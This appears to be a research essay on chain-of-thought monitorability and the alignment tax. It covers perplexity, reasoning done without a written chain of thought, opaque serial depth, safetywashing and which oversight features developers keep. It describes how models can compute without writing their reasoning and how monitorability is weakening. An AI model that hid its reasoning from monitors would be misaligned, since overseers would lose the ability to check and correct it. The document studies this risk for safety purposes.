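OpenAI's fuller account, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the model at the end of pretraining, has lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect.

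Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

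A plausible reason for the link with unwritten reasoning is that people leave out steps when they write. If a textbook gives a calculation and then its result, the model has to predict the result without any working in between, so learning to do the calculation in one pass improves its predictions. Since pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, better pretraining may let a model do more without writing.

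draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks developers to publish both measurements for their models. Correlations between models cannot settle the cause, however, because newer models with lower perplexity usually differ in many other ways. OpenAI also warns that performance without a chain of thought is an imperfect guide to monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning.

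Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without written reasoning by how long the same questions take a person. Across 43 sets of questions, models such as GPT-5.5 could answer about half of those that take a person around three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the horizon for models that write out their reasoning has grown about twice as fast, although that estimate comes from different tasks. Models have therefore come to depend more on written reasoning for their hardest work, even though they are improving quickly without it.

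Developers can also estimate part of the risk before they train a model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes measuring how much sequential computation a system can do without putting it into words. This can be worked out from the architecture and the way the system will run. By a simple count of layers, a 22-layer model has a depth of 22, or 44 if it runs through those layers twice. With a hundred continuous thoughts, its depth would be 2,200. The measure shows how much unwritten computation the design allows, so it complements tests of how much a trained model can really do.

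*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that Pachocki co-wrote, warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now support that warning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

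The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much the uncertainty about the output falls once the chain of thought is known:

information = H(output) − H(output | chain of thought)

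Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. This improvement required a separate reward, which is further evidence that performance and readability can change independently.

### Whether the successes are a fair sample

Readable reasoning may also seem to raise performance more often than it does, because people tend to remember the methods that raised it. Researchers kept citing process supervision and WebGPT partly because those methods produced better results. A method that made a model easier to check but less accurate would have had fewer users and less follow-up work, and its developers might never have published it.

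Suppose researchers try 40 ways to make models easier to supervise, and 10 of them improve performance. If nine of those 10 become well known, but only six of the other 30 do, a reader will come across 15 methods, of which 60% improve performance. Of the 40 methods tried, only 25% do.

Chain of thought was selected in a similar way. Developers train models to write out their steps because it raises accuracy, and would probably have dropped the practice if it had lowered accuracy. Today's models therefore show readable reasoning mainly where it helps performance, so they provide little evidence of how much it would hurt performance elsewhere.

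The objection has limits, because some methods that reduced performance were published, including the prover-verifier game and the form of question decomposition that made reasoning more faithful but less accurate than ordinary chain of thought. The filter can also leave out successes. Programmers write tests and divide code into small functions because this makes programs both more reliable and easier to check, but few people would list these habits as safety methods. The remembered cases probably overstate the pattern, but nobody can tell by how much from those cases alone.

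A fair count would start from a list of methods fixed before anyone looked at the results, such as every proposal in several laboratories' research plans over a certain period. It would include abandoned methods. It would also treat close variants as one method, so that step labels from people, from continuations and from model judges would not count as three successes for one idea.

Anyone counting these methods would then have to compare each one with the best ordinary alternative, using the same data and computing power and including the cost of labels. The choice of alternative can reverse the result. For example, the prover and verifier game produced a model that was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than one trained for right answers alone. The comparison would also have to include how easily people or weaker models could check the work, because a method that only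 raises accuracy is not an example of the pattern.

Finally, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons on newer models, because a method that counts as a success one year could show no improvement in another. Process reward models had a clear lead at choosing answers in OpenAI's 2023 experiment but almost none in Alibaba's rougher comparison two years later.

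## Whether a safety method that pays for itself helps safety

When OpenAI announced its 2023 result on step labels, it warned that any alignment tax could keep developers from using safer methods, because they are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. A method with a negative tax avoids this problem, so OpenAI thought its result could lead more developers to adopt process supervision, with "positive alignment side-effects".

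The argument depends on four claims:

1. Costs deter developers from using safer methods.
2. Developers will adopt a safer method if it improves performance.
3. The method keeps its safety benefit after developers adopt it.
4. That benefit outweighs any harm from making AI more capable sooner.

The history of the four methods suggests that developers can keep the part of a method that improves performance and drop the part that helped people supervise the model. This seems a bigger problem than the harm from faster progress, which critics have focused on.

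### Whether developers adopt what performs better

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn against safety work that makes models more capable, but they also advise researchers to reduce the drawbacks of safety features so that future developers will include more of them. Developers will accept one such drawback, a lower test score, for a better product. People preferred the answers of Ouyang and colleagues' RLHF models to GPT-3's, and RLHF became standard even though those models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests.

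A negative alignment tax, where a safety method also makes a model more capable, gives developers a reason to adopt the method only while they have no better alternative. Web search, task splitting and self-criticism have all spread in some form. Human labels for each reasoning step have not, although OpenAI had measured a negative tax for them. OpenAI had compared them only with a verifier trained on final answers, and DeepSeek later turned to outcome-only reinforcement learning instead.

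### Ought's reasons for building a product

Ought made a similar argument before OpenAI did. In 2022 it favoured "process-based" systems, built from steps that people can supervise, over "outcome-based" systems, trained on final results. Ought thought that nobody yet knew which approach would dominate, and that either could become entrenched, though outcome-based systems would be more firmly so. It therefore wanted to promote process-based systems before the field settled on outcome-based ones.

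Ought meant its research assistant, Elicit, to show that such a system could work. Its staff hoped other developers would copy the approach out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety. Elicit also gave the team quick feedback from users who cared about sound reasoning. It had about 1,500 users a month when Ought set out this plan and about 10,000 by August 2022.

One reader asked whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up capabilities research a lot, it would be just as useful for safety research. Ought also expected a benefit from moving machine learning towards systems that are easier to align.

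To improve safety, however, Elicit has to help safety researchers more than others, or move the field towards process-based systems. If it made every researcher 10% faster, developers would build dangerous systems sooner, and safety researchers would have done no more work by then than they would have without it. Ought planned to focus on safety researchers but said it was not yet doing this very well. In mathematics and programming, the field had moved towards outcome-based training by early 2025.

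### Christiano's defence of human feedback

RLHF raises the same question on a larger scale, because it helped turn language models into popular products. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. His main argument was that researchers had to build the basic solution before they could make progress on harder problems, partly because few people would worry about how RLHF might fail if nobody had tried it. More ambitious proposals, such as having models debate each other in front of a judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgements.

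Christiano gave several reasons to think faster progress did little harm. Other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, and training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Holding back useful methods would also lead people to underestimate what AI could do, so progress would be more abrupt when they found out. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

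Critics thought this was far too low. They credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that its release had an effect of one to four weeks, and thought OpenAI could have made a similar product by training on good sample conversations. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse and may have been trained without RLHF, but poor training data could also explain its behaviour.

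Christiano wanted an argument that an improvement to RLHF addressed an important failure before he counted it as progress on alignment. One such failure is wrong answers in fields where people cannot easily judge them and no other feedback exists. OpenAI's experiment with step labels did not test such a case, because a program could check the answers. But the method does not need a known answer. In a talk OpenAI published in July 2023, Hunter Lightman said this made the method suitable for proofs, although people qualified to label harder mathematics would be difficult to find.

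### Judging safety gains against capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general ability that comes as a side effect of safety research. In their view, a more capable model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so they ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid improving general capabilities at all.

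By this standard, much research on human preferences and truthfulness looks doubtful as safety research. People prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences tends to make models smarter. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence), and honesty (reporting what the model believes). Hendrycks and Mazeika class accuracy as a general capability and recommend working on the other two. WebGPT's gains from looking things up would therefore count mostly as capability. GopherCite's option to decline a question is closer to calibration, since it lets the system withhold answers that are probably bad.

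Defenders of useful safety research object to judging it by a ratio. They would rather subtract the harm from the benefit:

net benefit = S − X × C

A project's net benefit is S − XC, where S is the gain in safety, C is the speed-up in capabilities, and X is the safety lost per unit of speed-up. Suppose one project gives 1 unit of safety and no speed-up, while another gives 10 units of safety and 1 of speed-up. Their net benefits are 1 and 10 − X, so the second project is better whenever X is below 9. Ranking projects by the ratio S/C would always favour the first, because its speed-up is zero.

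Supporters of the stricter approach reply that researchers have strong incentives to underestimate the harm, so a rule against capability gains works better in practice than case-by-case estimates. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that many neglected safety problems need no advance in capabilities, and that many other people already work on capabilities. The two sides also define capability differently. Some defenders count it as a capability gain when a chatbot becomes easier to sell because it makes fewer false statements, but the critics distinguish commercial value from general intelligence.

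### Safety tests that mostly track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study that Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, measured how closely safety tests follow general capability. The team took models' results on 12 ordinary tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into a single score:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's result on one test, put on a common scale, and the weights w are chosen so that the score captures as much of the variation among models as possible. For 26 chat models, the score accounted for 71% of the variation. The researchers then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the score's ranking, where 100% means the rankings are identical.

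The correlation with capability was 81% for TruthfulQA, 78% for GPQA and 89% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY in scalable oversight experiments. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. But more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, which measures how often a model repeats the answer a user prefers. The correlation there was −67%.

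A developer could therefore raise its scores on about half of the safety tests in the study just by training a more capable model, and then present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also complain that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for process feedback and better mathematics scores.

TruthfulQA shows how a safety problem can shrink without targeted work. In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on this test than smaller ones. By 2024, more capable models, including those with no chat training, did better on its multiple-choice version. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems to general progress and work on those it won't solve.

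These correlations compare different models, so they do not show what a safety method does to a given model. A model's own GPQA score, for instance, does not measure whether a non-expert could supervise it. Controlled comparisons are more informative, and DeepMind's experiment comes close to what the critics ask for. Training on human solutions instead of final answers greatly reduced trace errors but barely changed the number of right answers. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can help, but say researchers tend to stop doing this in later work.

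DeepMind's result is good evidence that its method improved safety with little effect on capability, but developers have little incentive to adopt a method that barely improves capability. OpenAI's method produced a larger gain in correct answers, so developers have a much stronger incentive to use it, but critics also have more reason to call the work capabilities research.

### What the researchers were trying to do

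Ren and colleagues also argue that people call research "safety" because of who did it, which they call "safety by association". The work on step labels is a good test of this. In its announcement, OpenAI described reducing logical mistakes as a critical step towards aligned AI. But in his talk, Lightman said his team, MathGen, was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. He presented the project as the next step after earlier attempts to raise math scores, and discussed its implications for alignment near the end.

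Later accounts also describe MathGen as a team working on performance. TechCrunch (2025) reports that the team was considered instrumental in OpenAI's effort to build reasoning models, and quotes Lightman as saying it first aimed to improve mathematical reasoning. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that he was also on the team. Still, the paper's co-authors included Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team at OpenAI. The fairest description of the work is a performance project that some of its authors also valued for safety.

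The safety motive is clearer for the other methods. Ought was founded on the idea of supervising reasoning, and Jacob Hilton says he worked on WebGPT to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques so that people could judge models better.

A method can help oversight whatever its inventors wanted. Their motives matter mainly for estimating how much safety research sped up AI, because a team working on performance might have developed the same method anyway. Each method had a counterpart in research aimed at performance:

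| Method | Similar work aimed at performance | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding steps | Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text and step-by-step solutions | Before OpenAI's step labels |
| Splitting tasks | Least-to-most prompting | Four years after Ought's and Christiano's early work |
| Citing web pages | REALM and RAG, which retrieve documents | The year before WebGPT |
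| Self-criticism | Self-Refine | The year after OpenAI's critiques of summaries |

Safety research probably did little to speed up web search or mathematical reasoning, since others were already working on both. It may have done more for task splitting and self-criticism, where safety researchers published early versions of both. But models in 2018 were too weak to make much use of task splitting, so safety research sped it up by less than the four-year lead suggests.

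If other researchers would have found a method later, safety work is responsible only for the effects of having it earlier. Suppose a method makes AI research 2% faster and safety researchers introduce it six months early. AI progress is then 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 months, or about four days, ahead of where it would have been. This estimate leaves out the money and competition that a popular product can attract, which was the critics' main concern about ChatGPT.

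### What developers keep

A developer who adopts a method because it has a negative tax overall may still drop the part that improves safety. Suppose one part of a method adds 5 points of accuracy. Another part lets people supervise the model and adds 1 point, but uses money that could have added 3 points elsewhere. The whole method is worth 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 points, so a developer adopts it. The developer can then gain another 2 points by dropping the supervision part. If the developer cares only about performance, the safety benefit lasts only when the part that provides it adds at least as much performance as the same money would add elsewhere.

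The performance gains from step labels did not help safety. Oversight benefited from a person judging whether each step was sound, but performance mainly required information about which steps led to right answers. Developers found ways to get that information without people, and then trained strong models without any step labels.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that splitting a task into subquestions barely reduced accuracy. Having separate copies of the model answer the subquestions in isolation made the model harder to mislead but less accurate, so a developer interested only in accuracy would keep the subquestions and drop the isolation.

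Citations have lasted better because users want to see sources. But the research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested were much better at giving working links than at citing pages that supported their claims. Users notice a broken link at once, but they have to read the page to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Developers therefore have more commercial reason to fix broken links than to fix citations that don't support the claims.

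Written criticism is the most promising of the four methods, because the same text can improve an answer and show people where to look for mistakes. Fan and colleagues' verifier, which wrote out its checks, was far better at finding mistakes than a process reward model that gave only scores. The two also learned differently, but the result suggests that writing out the checks can help a verifier find mistakes. In Constitutional AI, large models revised their replies just as well without writing a critique first, but Anthropic kept the critiques, partly for transparency.

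Anthropic's choice shows that a developer can keep a safety feature for reasons other than performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several influences that could encourage this, including an organisation's safety culture, social pressure and regulation. These matter most when oversight has a real drawback, such as the extra computing that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax, because the hope of better performance gives a developer no reason to accept it.
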